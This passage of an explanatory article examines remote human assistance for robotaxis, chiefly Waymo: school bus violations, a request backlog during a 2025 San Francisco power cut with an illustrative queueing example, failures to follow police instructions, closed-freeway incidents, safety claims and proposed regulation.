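Whether the car should go depends on the stakes, as the value of a veto does in the off-switch game. If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only if the probability that the bus is loading is below about 1 per cent. The probability is still above that after one agent's "No", so the car should keep waiting, even though the agent is probably right. A "No" from a second agent would reduce the probability to 0.1 per cent, but only if the two agents' errors were independent. If the images were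 unclear, both might make the same mistake.

The NTSB's account doesn't establish what the car would have done without the agent's answer. If it would have waited until the stop arms folded back, the answer caused the violation. Otherwise, the agent missed a chance to prevent it.

### School bus violations caused by software

Remote advice doesn't explain all of Waymo's school bus violations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced a series of them to a software release in autumn 2025. Its cars are designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, but no collisions. By 17 November 2025, it had updated all 3,067 affected cars.

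The violations continued, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the earlier remedy had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the query covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after the update. Waymo said it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

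The lack of citations is encouraging, but citations depend on someone recording the violation. Koopman notes that Austin has enforcement cameras on its school buses, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses. NHTSA still has to establish what caused the later incidents. In the 12 January incident, the car did stop, so correcting the software fault alone wouldn't have prevented it.

### When too many cars asked at once

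A substation fire in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and left traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that they could cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

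Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and in at least one case emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, links the hotline delays to the same surge in requests, so the backlog affected the people trying to move the cars as well as the cars.

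A failure of mobile networks could also have left cars waiting, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had affected those networks. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested other possible causes, including that the cars rejected the advice they received or that Waymo managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's own account supports the idea that requests were backlogged, but doesn't show whether these other problems made the backlog worse.

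This example uses invented numbers to show how staffing that works well on ordinary days can fail in a power cut. A company has 400 cars on the road and 10 agents. Each answer takes half a minute, so together the agents can give 20 answers a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks a question about once every two hours, so the agents get only about 3.3 requests a minute and cars rarely wait.

During a power cut, each car drives for an average of 10 minutes after an answer before it has to ask again. If all 400 cars kept moving, they would send 40 requests a minute, twice what the agents can handle. The queue therefore grows until the cars still driving send only 20 requests a minute. Then 20 × 10 = 200 cars are driving and the other 200 are stopped, with 10 being helped by an agent and 190 waiting in the queue.

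| Situation | Driving time between questions | Cars waiting for an agent | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 10 agents | 120 minutes | Almost none | Almost none |
| Power cut, 10 agents | 10 minutes | 190 | 9.5 minutes |
| Power cut, 25 agents | 10 minutes | Fewer than 1 | About a second |
| Power cut, 10 agents, cars ask a quarter as often | 40 minutes | Almost none | Almost none |

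On ordinary days, a few agents can serve many cars because the cars have problems at different times. During the power cut, they all had the same problem at once. The real effect could be worse than in the example, because stopped cars can block others and cause more requests. Smith noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another.

The company in the example could hire more staff, make its cars ask less often or take some off the road. In its letter to Markey, Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Waymo paused its service that evening, but Koopman told Fortune that the company should have done so as soon as the trouble began.

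Waymo also decided to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The cars already had a rule for dark signals, so a confirmation might be worth a few seconds' wait but probably isn't worth blocking a junction for ten minutes. However, if the cars ask less often, nobody will catch the mistakes that a confirmation would have prevented.

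Smith argues that a system that pauses in an active lane to wait for advice, where a human driver wouldn't stop, may belong at Level 3 rather than Level 4. On this view, a car that needs a prompt answer to get out of traffic isn't fully responsible for its own safety.

### Instructions from police officers

Robotaxis also receive guidance from people on the road. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a report on the company's recall filing, gives the most detailed public account of a collision on 8 May 2026. Police were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and an officer signalled an approaching Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from its view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

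The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car followed an officer's directions before losing sight of the officer. The directions were correct, but the car didn't keep following them. An instruction to stop should normally stand until someone cancels it, even if the car can no longer see the person who gave it. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness, since it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Neither account of the May collision mentions remote staff. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November and filed a recall on 19 November.

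Also on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to block it with their vehicles. The California Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident. Here, too, a car failed to follow human guidance, but the guidance came from police in front of it. The accounts don't establish whether the software failed to recognise the instruction or gave priority to something else.

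Remote staff can help police when the connection works. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer who needed to move a Waymo car at the scene of a shooting in Austin. He got into the driver's seat after about 30 seconds, switched off the automation while in contact with Waymo, and drove the car into a parking garage. The whole process took less than three minutes, according to Waymo.

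### Closed freeways and the safety record

Human advice appears to have played no part in Waymo's incidents in freeway construction zones. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed such incidents to cars that failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. A car that doesn't recognise a closed lane won't ask staff about it, so faster or better-trained remote staff wouldn't have helped unless someone was also watching the car.

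Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway trips in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" to people in work zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban remains until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo has also suspended freeway trips in other states.

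Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo listed eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. At the end of November, it still had no permanent fix.

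In its defence, Waymo claimed in its February letter that its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over 127 million miles. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports a more recent company claim of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes. These are Waymo's own figures, but *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that the cars' crash rate per million miles was falling.

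The record is consistent with the incidents because a car can crash less often than a human driver overall and still handle a few rare situations badly. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's rate of school bus violations was perhaps ten times that of human drivers. Entering a closed lane doesn't add to the crash count if no workers are in the car's path. As with supervised cars, the record covers the software and its human helpers together.

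### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no general federal standard for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Zoox, however, operates under a federal exemption that allows remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. In 2023, an industry group published a voluntary guide to remote assistance. Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its operation against the guide, and says it passed.

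California regulates remote staff more directly. Zoox's letter refers to training requirements in the state's rules, and Nuro says the DMV reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to its permits. In April 2026, the DMV adopted rules that let it impose targeted restrictions on driverless fleets and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. These rules make the company answerable for a violation whether its software or a remote agent caused it.

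Members of Congress have called for further rules and an investigation. Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced a bill on where remote staff work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting. Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, asked the Department of Transportation to investigate the use of overseas staff. A San Mateo congressman introduced a federal bill to set standard procedures for when driverless vehicles encounter emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026).

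Requiring remote agents to be licensed and based in the US might improve their knowledge of traffic law, but the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was already in Michigan. Mandatory reporting would address a larger problem, the lack of evidence on whether the guidance prevents more harm than it causes. Regulators could estimate this if companies had to disclose how often agents answer, how often their answers change the car's plan and how many answers are wrong.

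*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a bill that would let Washington, DC, limit remote operators' hours, require them to have driving licences, and set a ratio of operators to vehicles. A ratio based on ordinary days could still allow a backlog like the one in the queue example, where one agent for every 40 cars was enough until the power failed. A limit on waiting times would address backlogs more directly, particularly if companies had to take cars off the road before the queue became too long.
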